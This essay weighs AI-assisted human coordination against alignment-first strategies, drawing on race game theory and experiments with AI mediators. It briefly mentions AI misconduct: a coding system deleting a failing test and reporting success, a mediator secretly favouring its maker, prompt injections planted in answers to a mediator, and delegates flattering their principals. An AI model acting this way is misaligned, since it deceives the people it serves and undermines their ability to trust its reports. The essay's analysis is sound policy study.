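# Should AI be used to improve human coordination before alignment is tackled directly?

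## The question, the terms and the four answers

Companies and governments compete to develop artificial intelligence (AI), but AI may also help them reach and keep agreements. Some writers on AI strategy would therefore first use AI to help people reason together and strike bargains, hoping that a better-coordinated humanity will then handle more powerful systems with care. In the more familiar plan, researchers first make AI systems dependable, and those systems later help resolve human disputes. Other writers would do both at once, and a few deny that the two tasks are separate.

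Suppose two AI companies are each about to train a much larger model, and the safety staff at each want six more months of testing. Each company would wait if it could count on the other to wait, but neither can, so both go ahead. An outsider then offers them an AI mediator, an AI system that serves all the parties to a negotiation and should favour none of them. The mediator would read both companies' confidential test results and schedules, search for terms that both would sign, and disclose to each only what the terms require. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes roughly this kind of intermediary in *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*. The paper describes AI systems secure enough that people could show them sensitive information without fear that it would spread.

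Suppose the mediator costs ten million dollars, and the philanthropist could instead spend the money on researchers who would make the two companies' models safer. A working mediator would give every safety team in both companies six more months, and safety research does little good if nobody has time to apply it. But the mediator is an AI system too, and if it secretly favours the company that trained it, the bargain may be worse than no bargain.

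### The terms

*Alignment* means getting an AI system to try to do what the people it answers to intend. If a programmer asks a coding system to make a failing test pass, an aligned system fixes the program, while a misaligned one might delete the test and report success. Some writers use the word more broadly, to mean that an AI's effects are good for humanity. A system can meet the first definition but not the second if it faithfully helps a fraudster cheat people.

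A *principal* is the person or body an agent acts for, as a client is the principal of a lawyer. If each company in the example sent its own AI system to bargain, each system would be an AI delegate with one principal. The mediator has two principals who want different things.

*Coordination*, a topic page on the online forum LessWrong, defines the term as "the ability of multiple agents to work together". A narrower sense is more useful here, in which people or organisations act together to reach an outcome that none of them could secure alone. The six-month wait is an example, because a company that waited by itself would only fall behind. Situations like this, where everyone ends up worse off if each party does what is best for itself, are called *collective action problems*. Coordination also includes how a group forms a view when its members believe different theories, and how it sets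 priorities when they want different things.

*Superintelligence* is AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field, including virology and diplomacy. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it outperforms experts in only one field.

The word "alignment" can also cover two tasks that need separate treatment: making a system serve its principal, and deciding whose wishes count, and for how much, when principals disagree. In *Could AI Drive Transformative Social Progress?*, Parson, Lempert and colleagues (2019) distinguish these more carefully than much later writing does. They first require that an AI system act as "a faithful agent of its intended beneficiary", even where that conflicts with its maker's interests. This is hard even with one person, because the system has to infer lasting values from behaviour that often reflects a passing impulse.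 It will make mistakes and must recognise when to ask.

Success at that task would still leave the other one open. With several people there are several measures of welfare, and Parson and colleagues point out that even game theory may not identify a single outcome, because a bargaining situation can have more than one Nash equilibrium (a set of choices in which no party gains by changing its own choice alone). Suppose the leading company will accept a wait of two months and its rival wants six. A mediator that understood both of them perfectly would still need a rule for dividing the gains. They consider two designs. A single AI agent accountable to the whole group would have to know the preferences of everyone the decision affects, which they think would be very difficult. Delegates that each represented one party would know that party's preferences better, but somebody would have to constrain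 how they bargain, for instance by forbidding them to shift harm onto people who aren't represented, which in this example means nearly everyone.

Parson and colleagues also note in parentheses that efforts to align advanced AI with human values assume that "these are known and agreed". Much of the later dispute depends on that assumption.

### The four answers

Douglas (2025), in *'AI for societal uplift' as a path to victory*, argues for the **coordination-first view**. Almost nobody wants the world to end, he reasons, so if people do end it, the cause will be mishandled collective action problems, badly steered institutions and poor judgement of the facts. AI that helps with those failings would address the cause of the danger. Builders can also start on many of the tools without waiting for anyone else, partial success is still useful, and much of the progress makes further progress easier.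 Douglas thinks that with enough progress, humanity could put off the alignment problem for as long as it needed to. On this view, the philanthropist should pay for the mediator.

Defenders of the **alignment-first view** can reply that every such tool is itself an AI system. If nobody knows how to make a system do what its principals intend, nobody can safely rely on it to carry secrets between rivals, and the risk grows as the system becomes more capable. They can also argue that alignment is the harder problem and that solving it first would make coordination easier. A commenter under Douglas's post doubted that the language models of 2025 would do more for coordination than the internet had, which he thought was not much. He put more hope in aligned AIs that surpass the best human experts at negotiation and politics. Another commenter, under the LessWrong essay *Gradual Paths to Collective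 Flourishing*, cites *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of AI development. On this commenter's reading, *AI 2027* treats designing a joint AI, Consensus-1, as easy for rivals once alignment has proved soluble. The scenario illustrates what the alignment-first view promises, but it isn't evidence that events would go this way. On this view, the philanthropist should fund alignment researchers.

The **parallel view** is that neither plan is safe enough to rely on alone, so the philanthropist should divide her money between them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a March 2025 paper about a period in which AI would speed up its own improvement, argues that preparation has to cover much more than alignment because that period would bring so many other disorienting developments. The advice to fund both plans is sensible, but it doesn't tell her how much to give to each. Greg Colbourn also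 objected, in a comment on the paper, that it assumes someone can align or control a superintelligence at all, and said he knew of no sound argument for this. If he is right, money spent on aligning superintelligence would be wasted, and the remaining option would be an agreement not to build it.

The **one-problem view** is that an AI system that fails to do what its principals intend and a government that fails to do what its citizens intend are two cases of the same failure. Progress on either would then be progress on both, so neither could come first and the philanthropist would have no real choice to make. Douglas lists a version of this view among the difficulties of his own proposal. He says society might have to solve a "civilizational alignment problem" that is hard in ways that resemble the technical one.

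### What "first" means

People who argue over these answers use "first" in at least three senses, and many of their disagreements come from sliding between them.

Sometimes they mean first in time. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) asks which of the large changes AI may bring will come earliest. Its reason for asking is that the world may look very different by the time the biggest challenges appear. What comes first in time need not be the most important. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario offered as a recommendation and not a forecast, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to the summary in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the two powers begin with a verified deal and then spend a cautious decade solving alignment. A main reason coordination comes first in this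 scenario is that alignment needs the decade.

"First" can also mean first in funding, which concerns where the next dollar or able graduate should go. Douglas's 2025 post makes this kind of claim when it recommends a massive increase in collective reasoning and coordination, "potentially as an even higher priority than technical alignment". The claim depends on how hard each task is and how many people already work on it. When a reader later objected that making the general public reasonable is far harder than aligning AI, Douglas answered that he was not sure, because aligning AI also seems really hard and "reasonable enough" might turn out easier than "aligned enough". He would move a bit more of the total effort towards coordination. Someone could accept this claim about the margin while believing that alignment matters more overall.

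The strongest sense is a logical precondition, where one task cannot succeed until the other has. The alignment-first worry about the mediator has this form, and so does the opposite worry that companies in a race will never take the time that alignment requires. A true claim of this kind would override the other two senses, because no amount of funding can produce a mediator that is impossible to build. Such claims are also the easiest to overstate. A mediator for one negotiation has to be trustworthy at one task, under whatever checks the parties impose, whereas a superintelligence would have to be trustworthy at nearly everything. Even if the superintelligence needs a deep solution to alignment, the mediator may not.

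The exchange about the internet shows how people mix up the senses. The commenter who put his hopes in aligned, superhuman negotiators was making a claim about preconditions, that the most powerful coordination tools will need aligned AI. Douglas's reply was about timing. He liked the idea of such systems and said people could prepare for them by trying out weaker versions now, so that institutions would be readier to adopt the strong ones. Both men could be right, even though they seem to disagree, and the philanthropist could act on both opinions by funding a cheap mediator for a low-stakes dispute this year.

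### Where the question came from

In 2019 hardly anyone asked whether coordination or alignment should come first. Parson and colleagues, a working group whose paper appeared in a series at the University of California, Los Angeles, wanted to correct a lopsided debate in which people described AI disasters and their mechanisms in some detail but AI's benefits only superficially. The group drew on an older hope. When markets and liberal states were young, many observers expected them to make people more equal as well as freer, and for a while they did, until industrial economies of scale concentrated capital. The group asked whether AI could fulfil that hope, and imagined AI assistants that bargained for ordinary people and AI-mediated politics that gave more influence to civil argument than to outrage. It also worried about who would pay for such systems, since they would not make their developers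 rich. The paper treats alignment as one of several requirements and does not rank it against coordination.

A later question on LessWrong, from a would-be founder looking for something to build, added a deadline by asking how AI could significantly improve human coordination between then and the run-up to superintelligence. The question covered agreements ranging from treaties between states to a single laboratory team's decision about what to work on. The questioner was unsure which tools would become feasible early enough to matter, and whether any purpose-built tool would work better than a good prompt given to the next, stronger model. Another LessWrong post, *Coordination explosion before intelligence explosion*, observed that language models were improving quickly at extracting usable information from messy sources, which is much of what a group needs to act together.

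In *The Choice Transition*, Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D (2024) describe a succession of blind forces, from physics through biological evolution to culture, none of which aimed at what came after it. (Raymond D is Raymond Douglas, who researches agency and optimisation.) They argue that humanity can see some way ahead but cannot yet coordinate well enough to choose its path fully.

Douglas turned this outlook into a strategy in a post of 4 July 2025, where he ranked coordination as possibly above alignment. Forethought has since worked on the practical side in a series of articles on tools for reasoning and coordination. The series makes a modest claim for these tools: in a "more sensible world", the challenges of advanced AI might still defeat humanity, but not through unforced errors.

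By July 2026, when Douglas published *Epistemics and Coordination: It's complicated!*, the area was attracting a lot of money. "Epistemics" here refers to how people come to believe what they believe. Douglas observed that many people's unspoken plan is to align AI and then let it repair democracy. He wrote that one could as well do the reverse: "solve politics and ignorance, and then just be reasonable about advanced AI". This sums up the coordination-first view, but Douglas does not quite hold it. He lists ways it could fail, and would rather people pursue every plausible path at once until the paths begin to compete seriously with each other. That is the parallel view with a larger share for coordination. One of the problems he lists is that some people would knowingly accept the danger of the AI race, because they hope advanced AI will arrive in time to save their own lives or their parents'.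 He still thinks it largely true that the race is a huge misunderstanding, which better information and institutions could clear up.

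## Why AI developers race when most would prefer caution

Better information would end the AI race if the race were only a misunderstanding, but not if racing benefits even a company that fully understands the danger. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said he would prefer that too, but added that an enforceable agreement to slow down together was very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote both men and ask why coordination is so hard when the rivals seem to want the same thing.

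### Two companies, two games

Game theorists study such situations by giving each player a number for each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the player prefers. Each of the two companies that would like six more months of testing can either be careful, which means waiting, or race.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

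If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by racing. Racing is better for A either way. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although both would have gotten 3 by being careful. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*, and it can happen even when both companies understand the situation. Promising to be careful doesn't change the outcome, because each company would gain by breaking its promise whether or not the other kept its own.

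Now suppose both companies come to believe that a lone racer endangers itself, because it may lose control of the model it rushes out. Racing alone still brings profits, but the danger cuts its value from 4 to 2. A now prefers to be careful if it expects B to be careful, since 3 is more than 2, but it still races if it expects B to race. This is an *assurance game*, also known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma. It has two stable outcomes, one where both are careful and one where both race.

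A's choice depends on how much it trusts B to be careful. Let p be the probability A assigns to that. A's expected payoff is 3p if it is careful and 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1, if it races. Being careful is better when 3p > p + 1, which means p is above one half.

A better understanding of the danger can turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, provided that both companies share it. If only A learns of the danger, B still wants to race whatever A does, so A expects this and races too. In the assurance game, a mediator can get both companies to be careful by raising each one's confidence that the other will be careful above one half. Trust doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma, because a company that is certain its rival will be careful still gains 4 by racing. The companies then need an enforceable agreement, with a high enough chance of detection and a large enough penalty to remove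 that gain.

### Which game the developers are in

The 2026 LessWrong post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* argues that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, as many people who discuss it assume, only if the players think disaster is unlikely enough. In its model, each of two sides can build superintelligence or pause. A side that builds it and aligns it gains W, but a side that fails to align it causes a disaster that costs everyone D. If neither builds, both get zero. If the probability of failure is q, a side that builds alone can expect (1 − q)W − qD. When that sum is above zero, each side would rather build if the other pauses, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When q is greater than W/(W + D), each side would rather pause if the other does, and the game is an assurance game.

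If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, an agreement becomes stable once the risk of disaster, q, reaches 10 per cent. If disaster is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent. According to the post, Amodei and Elon Musk have each put the risk at 10 per cent or more, so by their own estimates an agreement could well be stable. A commenter replied that the value of winning, W, may be far larger than this supposes, because building superintelligence quickly could let the person in charge of a company live almost for ever instead of dying of old age. If W is as large as the harm from disaster, D, the threshold rises to 50 per cent.

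The formula does not include the harm of losing to a rival, even though fear of losing is the usual reason people give for racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed intolerable. The two-company game shows how the formula and this warning can both be right. If the payoff of a lone careful company in the assurance game drops from 0 to −3, the outcome where both are careful is still stable, but being careful is now the better choice only if p is above four fifths. Fear of losing therefore doesn't bring back the prisoner's dilemma, but it means that mutual caution requires more trust than bitter rivals are likely to have.

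Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from two assumptions held by people who want the United States to race: that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and that states care most about survival. They argue that, if so, a race also raises the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of the technology, so the states face a trust dilemma. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, are more pessimistic. Their paper for RAND, an American policy research organisation, is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. They find that two countries will tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risk. When the perceived risk is larger, the countries may still accelerate,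 but cooperation becomes more stable. Their basic model assumes that exactly one of the countries will develop AGI whatever they decide. Caution in the model can therefore make AGI less dangerous but can't prevent it, and prevention is the option that interests Katzke and Futerman most.

Rivals are seldom evenly matched, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race between two states in which one can be ahead. A state that races and wins runs a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, and a state that pauses runs none. If the states are evenly matched, the winner gets everything and small leads usually decide the result, the model's formulas imply that both states race when losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Above about 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does. Between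 those values they are in an assurance game, where each does better to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races.

When one state is well ahead, the leader may prefer to pause, but the laggard may race because it sees its only chance to overtake. Assurances from the laggard would be useless, because the leader would be right not to believe them. Reducing the advantage of winning over losing would help more, and Roussel and colleagues find that this makes a joint pause stable at lower levels of fear. A bargain that promised the laggard a share of the leader's benefits might reduce that advantage.

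The game can also change as the technology advances. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms keep improving a technology until they choose to stop, and each step forward risks a disaster that permanently wipes out both firms' profits. Suppose another month of development would raise a firm's future profits by 3 per cent and carry a 1 per cent chance of disaster. The firm continues whatever its rival does. Later, when another month adds less profit and more danger, the firm would rather stop if its rival stops too. If the firms are rational and see each other's decisions at once, the race ends no later than this point. But the firms count a disaster only as lost profit and ignore the harm to everyone else, so even two perfectly coordinated firms could go further than the public would want.

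All of these models assume that players respond to the danger once they know about it. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested that assumption on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Participants raced in pairs for at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and earned more immediately. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

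Participants facing a maximum of 90 per cent did not choose the unsafe option significantly less often than those facing 60 per cent, and their attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had done so in the round before, and those who had fallen behind tended to take more risks than those ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, so the patterns need to be tested in a new experiment. The risk also fell on one player, whereas an AI disaster would hit everybody. Still, the result suggests that facts about the danger may not calm a race without some assurance about what the rival is doing.

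### What rivals learn about each other

Knowing more about a rival can make a race more dangerous. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) showed this in *Racing to the precipice*, with a model that several later writers build on. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

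Suppose no team knows its own capability or its rivals'. A team that cuts its safety level s by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, the cut only adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain, εse/µ, equals the expected loss, ε/n, when s = µ/(en). Teams therefore take fewer precautions when they have more rivals (larger n) or hate them more (larger e). They take more precautions when µ is large, because skill then matters more to who wins than skipping precautions does.

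Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In every column the risk rises with enmity and, usually, with the number of teams. Extra teams can lower the risk if µ is high and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win. The risk also rises from left to right. When all capabilities are public, the leading team takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. With full enmity and a lead of 0.1, it chooses a safety level of 0.1, and disaster follows nine times out of ten. Teams that don't know the race is close have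 no reason to cut their precautions so far. Public knowledge can still be safer than private knowledge if both µ and enmity are low.

The result depends partly on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, let luck affect who wins. In their model, states that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are evenly matched and drop their precautions, or that one is far ahead and compete less. The second effect is larger unless small leads nearly always decide the race, so in most cases public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge. They note that Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. They argue that American uncertainty about German progress was part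 of the reason development took priority over safety.

Fudenberg and Koh study a different kind of information, namely whether a rival has stopped. If this news travels slowly, two firms can race until disaster, because neither expects its own halt to produce a response in time. Faster news eventually helps, but its effect depends on trust when each firm thinks its rival is probably sensible but may be the type that never stops. If trust is low, both race until disaster, while if trust is high, the chance that two sensible firms race forever becomes very small. At intermediate levels of trust, better monitoring can at first do harm, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped when it would otherwise have stopped at once. Stopping early becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough.

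These results make it important for people who build coordination tools to choose what the tools reveal. A public tracker of each company's progress could show two bitter rivals that they are about even, which is the worst thing for them to learn in Armstrong and colleagues' model. A tool that confirms only that both companies are still waiting gives each the assurance it needs without revealing who is ahead. The mediator that reads both companies' test results and passes on only what the bargain requires is closer to this second design, though keeping progress secret would matter as much as reporting compliance accurately. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can also interfere with the trust that an agreement needs. The teams in their model keep competing after they learn about each other, so the results may not apply to teams that exchange the same facts as part of an enforceable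 agreement.

### A few developers and a large public

The number of teams mattered in that model because each extra rival intensified the competition. The economist Mancur Olson gave a more general reason why numbers matter in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He studied public goods, which are benefits that are hard to keep from others, such as clean air. In a large group, each member gains little from its own contribution, so members *free-ride*, meaning that they enjoy the benefit and leave others to provide it. Large groups usually need rewards or penalties aimed at individual members. A small group is more likely to provide the good, and one member may even gain enough from it to provide all of it alone.

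By this standard, a handful of leading AI developers should be an easy case. Raymond Douglas suggested in the discussion under *'AI for societal uplift' as a path to victory* that power over AI may be easier to steer because it is very concentrated. He also thought that the average head of a leading AI company is somewhat worried about causing extinction, while the average head of a social media company may not mind making a product that is bad for the world. Safety research fits Olson's hopeful case quite well, because a company with a lot to lose from its own accidents has reason to pay for a new safety technique even if rivals copy it for free.

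Restraint is harder to supply than research. A company can produce research by funding it alone, but pausing alone may prevent nothing, because one racer is enough to cause a disaster. All the leading developers would have to take part, along with any newcomer able to catch up while they waited. There are also more players than companies. Abraham and colleagues describe overlapping races among states, firms and researchers. Roussel and colleagues add that many people inside each nation are playing games of their own, and give the example of the United States, where the ruling party has to think about a presidential election every four years. It would therefore be hard to hold the developers to a pause, even though there are few enough of them to bring together easily.

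Olson also argued that small groups with a concentrated interest tend to get their way over large majorities whose members each have only a little at stake. In AI, the developers are the small group and nearly everyone else is the majority. Roussel and colleagues cite a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The Future of Life Institute, which ran the poll, campaigns for a prohibition and employs two of the paper's authors, so the exact figure should be treated with some caution. But even if the figure is right, the majority could fail to influence policy, since few of its members would gain much by trying. A coordination tool available only to the developers could make this worse, because although it might help them agree on a pause, it might instead help them agree to oppose regulation.

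### Ignorance and invisible damage

A catastrophe could also happen even if developers cooperate. A commenter on Douglas's post objected that humanity might destroy itself because "we didn't understand important stuff well enough in time". His deliberately strange example was an AI that would consume the Sun once it could prove a certain famous theorem. Two companies could keep every promise, wait six months, test their models and still release this AI together, because nobody had thought of the right test. In the two-company game, neither would then get the 3 it had expected for being careful.

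Douglas conceded that he had passed over a lot, and that "epistemics" was a stretch as a name for all of it. Assadi makes a similar concession about coordination in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, which studies futures that almost nobody would choose but that competition brings about anyway. His historical example is farming, which spread because farming societies could feed more people and win more land, although early farmers were worse nourished and sicker than hunter-gatherers. Assadi focuses on coordination as a way to escape such outcomes, but he adds in a footnote that humanity would also need far more knowledge of the long-run results of its actions. He leaves open whether it can get that knowledge.

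One reply is that ignorance and racing are connected. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that racing encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder, and companies that wait have more time to find out what they have missed. The history of the atomic bomb gives some support to each side. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that the physicist Edward Teller feared a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged the American government to delay for more calculations and tests. The scientists showed that this was improbable, though some kept worrying until after the first explosion. An agreement with Germany could not have answered this question of physics, but delay would have given the physicists longer to answer it. The objection therefore shows that coordination is not sufficient for safety, but it does not refute the weaker claim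 that coordination makes dangerous ignorance easier to cure.

AI may also lack the features that have helped people solve other problems of this type. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) compares AI with fishing. Fishing crews meet season after season, so those who respect a quota can punish those who don't. Overfishing also reduces the cheat's own future catch, and everyone can see the decline. These pressures can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. The post argues that none of them works in the same way for AI, because a lead in AI doesn't run out with use, the first to reach superintelligence may win permanently, and one company cannot easily see another's safety failures. Nuclear rivals could at least retaliate, detect each other's tests and spend decades building treaties.

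The post contains the best reply to its own argument, which is that a lone racer wins its prize only if it can align what it builds, and racing makes that less likely. Anyone who accepts this already values the lone racer's payoff at 2 rather than 4. With AI, though, evidence and persuasion would have to change people's minds, because nothing will force the change on them as a falling catch does in fishing. Developers have also had repeated rounds so far, since they release one model after another and rivals can respond to each release. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms stop before any disaster because they can watch each other, so AI developers may not need to see as much damage before they stop if they can see what their rivals are doing.

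Roussel and colleagues think opinion is already shifting without a catastrophe. In 2023, the Biden administration ordered developers to share safety test results with the government, and 28 countries signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that raised concerns about catastrophic risks. These steps show more concern than restraint, and concern can give way to rivalry. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, now cite the danger of losing ground to competitors.

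## How AI could help people reach agreements

Two companies that would both rather wait still have to settle how long to wait, what counts as waiting, and what the company in front should get for giving up part of its lead. Forethought's sketches of coordination tools describe two ways AI could help with such bargaining. *Fast facilitation* is for groups whose members mostly need to find out what the others think and what they could all accept. *Automated negotiation* is for parties whose interests conflict, so each wants its own advocate.

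### Fast facilitation

In this design, an AI mediator serves a group of 3 to 300 people, who needn't all be available at the same time. The mediator reads whatever the group has written about the decision, then briefly interviews each member in private. It combines the interviews into a map of the main considerations and where people agree and disagree, and looks up facts where they would help. It also identifies which members are most likely to know something that would change the map, and asks key people to correct a summary. Then it proposes a statement or a next step. People approve it or complain, and the mediator revises it until support is as broad as possible.

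If forty safety researchers from the two companies wanted a common position on the wait, an hour's meeting would give each of them ninety seconds to speak, and the junior staff would probably say less. The mediator could interview all forty at once, for as long as each had something to say. A researcher who thinks her company's test results are worse than her managers admit could tell the mediator, which could include the concern in the summary without naming her.

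Language models are good at gathering and condensing information, and Forethought considers the whole design fairly feasible. It is less sure that current models can accurately map an ongoing argument. A participant might also lie to the mediator or hide instructions to it in an answer (*prompt injection*). Forethought suggests that transparency may be enough protection, because members could search the record for abuse. But a record that open would discourage the researcher with the bad test results from confiding in the mediator. Forethought's alternative is a service that confirms a confidential claim without revealing it, which is much harder to build than a note-taking chatbot.

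### What the experiments found

The best-known working example is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind presented in the journal *Science* in 2024. They named it after the political theorist Jürgen Habermas, who stressed the role of communication in reaching mutual understanding. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Each member of a small group writes a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts a batch of possible group statements, for instance 32. A second model predicts from each person's paragraph how that person would rank the drafts. The system counts these predicted rankings as votes in a ranked-choice election and shows the group the drafts that do best. The members rank those drafts themselves, criticise the winner in writing, and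 rank a revised batch. The process takes about fifteen minutes per question.

Participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those written by human mediators, and the machine took seconds to write them, while the mediators took several minutes. Groups were less divided afterwards. Participants approved of revised statements more than first drafts, even after accounting for the extra time they had put in. The researchers also tested the system with parts removed and found that the simulated election contributed most to its success. They got similar results with a representative sample of the British public. Tessler was the first author of both papers, so this summary comes from people who helped build the machine.

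Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*. They put 879 people into groups of three to help divide $7,200 of real money among nine charities. In each of three rounds, the members privately divided a budget among three of the charities, discussed it by text for five minutes, and privately divided it again. The researchers measured how much closer the members' divisions were after the discussion. Groups that agreed more got a larger say in where the money went, so everyone had a reason to reach agreement.

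Parisi and colleagues' first experiment, with 204 people, compared three AI models as facilitators. Their second, with 675 people, compared two styles of facilitation with none. One facilitator mainly summarised the discussion, while the other watched for common failures, such as drifting off the topic or agreeing too early. Neither produced significantly more agreement than no facilitation. They designed this experiment to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting quite a small effect, so they are unlikely to have missed a large one.

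Participants still preferred having a facilitator, even though it did not bring them closer together. Their most common reason was that it made the discussion more inclusive, but neither the surveys nor the transcripts showed people taking part more equally. The facilitators also moved some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points. Worryingly, participants reported more trust in the process under the conditions in which this happened. Parisi and colleagues found the shifts in an exploratory analysis, so other researchers should check them.

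Part of the gap between these two results may come from the design. The Habermas Machine drafts many statements and tests them against each member's predicted vote, whereas a facilitator in the charity task was a chatbot with instructions and five minutes to work. The tasks also differ, because a group can approve a vague statement but has to divide money in exact amounts. Vagueness can't fully explain the gap, since the Habermas Machine's groups did move closer in their opinions. It still matters for the two companies, because an agreement to pause needs numbers. Both might happily endorse "development should proceed with appropriate caution" and still disagree about whether to wait two months or six.

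AI facilitators may be more useful for bringing out what people know. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay and Rothschild (2025) asked 1,475 people in 281 live groups to choose a city for an imaginary sporting event. Members held different facts, so a group had to pool them to find the best city. Each group had no facilitator, a single message urging members to share information, a human facilitator, or an AI facilitator. Groups with the AI shared more information because it raised the engagement of the least active members. This seems to conflict with the charity task, where participation did not change, but the city groups were larger, at about five people each, and may have left more room for a quiet member to drop out.

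None of these experiments involved rivals with much to lose. The charity money went to neither side of any argument, and nobody in the city task had a reason to keep a fact secret. Participants also couldn't leave the discussion for a more profitable alternative, as a company can by going back to racing its rivals. The findings therefore apply better to committees and citizens' panels than to bargaining between competitors.

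Even mediators that work well may save people less effort than they seem to. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that an AI mediator can combine thousands of opinions, but that the participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion moves on. It proposes giving each person an AI representative that deliberates in their place.

### Automated negotiation

Forethought's design for automated negotiation gives representatives of this kind a central role. Each party has an AI delegate, which reads the party's documents and asks about anything they leave unclear until it has a working model of what the party wants. The delegates then bargain through a confidential AI mediator like the one the philanthropist might fund. A trusted third party runs the mediator. If a delegate can't confidently predict its party's view on something important, it asks. At the end, each party receives a proposal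 and an account of what it would have to give up to get more.

The leading company in the example will accept a two-month wait, and its rival wants six months. The leading company's delegate might learn that the company would wait four months if the rival shared the cost of testing. The rival's delegate might learn that its company most fears a launch just before its next round of fundraising. Human negotiators would guard both facts, since each reveals a weakness. A mediator that kept both confidential could propose a four-month wait with shared testing and a launch date after the fundraising. Both companies would gain, because each would give way on the point it cared about less.

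People can build a rough version of this now. Forethought suggests starting with decisions like the office thermostat setting or a meeting agenda, where a leak or a mistake would do little harm. It acknowledges that nobody can yet provide the security that high-stakes negotiation needs, or reliably make a delegate serve its principal's real interests even when flattery would please the principal more.

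Rivals can also compete through the instructions they give their delegates. The leading company could tell its delegate to reject any wait longer than two months, hoping that the rival would give in, while the rival tells its own to reject any wait shorter than six. The talks would then fail even though both companies would have accepted four months. *AI Mediators* (2026), a position paper, treats the design of an agent as a strategic choice and argues that mediation should begin at the design stage, before the agents meet. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that researchers should examine how AI agents negotiate as well as how well they perform.

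### Coase and the cost of making a deal

The economic case for these tools goes back to Ronald Coase, who argued in 1960 that people could settle many conflicts privately if bargaining cost them nothing. Suppose running machines at night is worth $500 a week to a factory owner, and the noise costs the neighbours $800 a week in lost sleep. The machines will stop without a regulator, whichever side has the legal right. If the owner has the right to make noise, the neighbours can pay him $650 a week to stop, and both sides gain. If the neighbours have the right to quiet, the owner won't pay the $800 a week it would take to change their minds.

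But suppose the $800 loss is spread over 400 neighbours, who each lose $2. If it costs $3 to find each neighbour and agree on a contribution, arranging the deal costs more than the quiet is worth, and the owner keeps his machines running. Economists call such obstacles *transaction costs*, which include the costs of finding the other parties, negotiating with them and making people keep their word.

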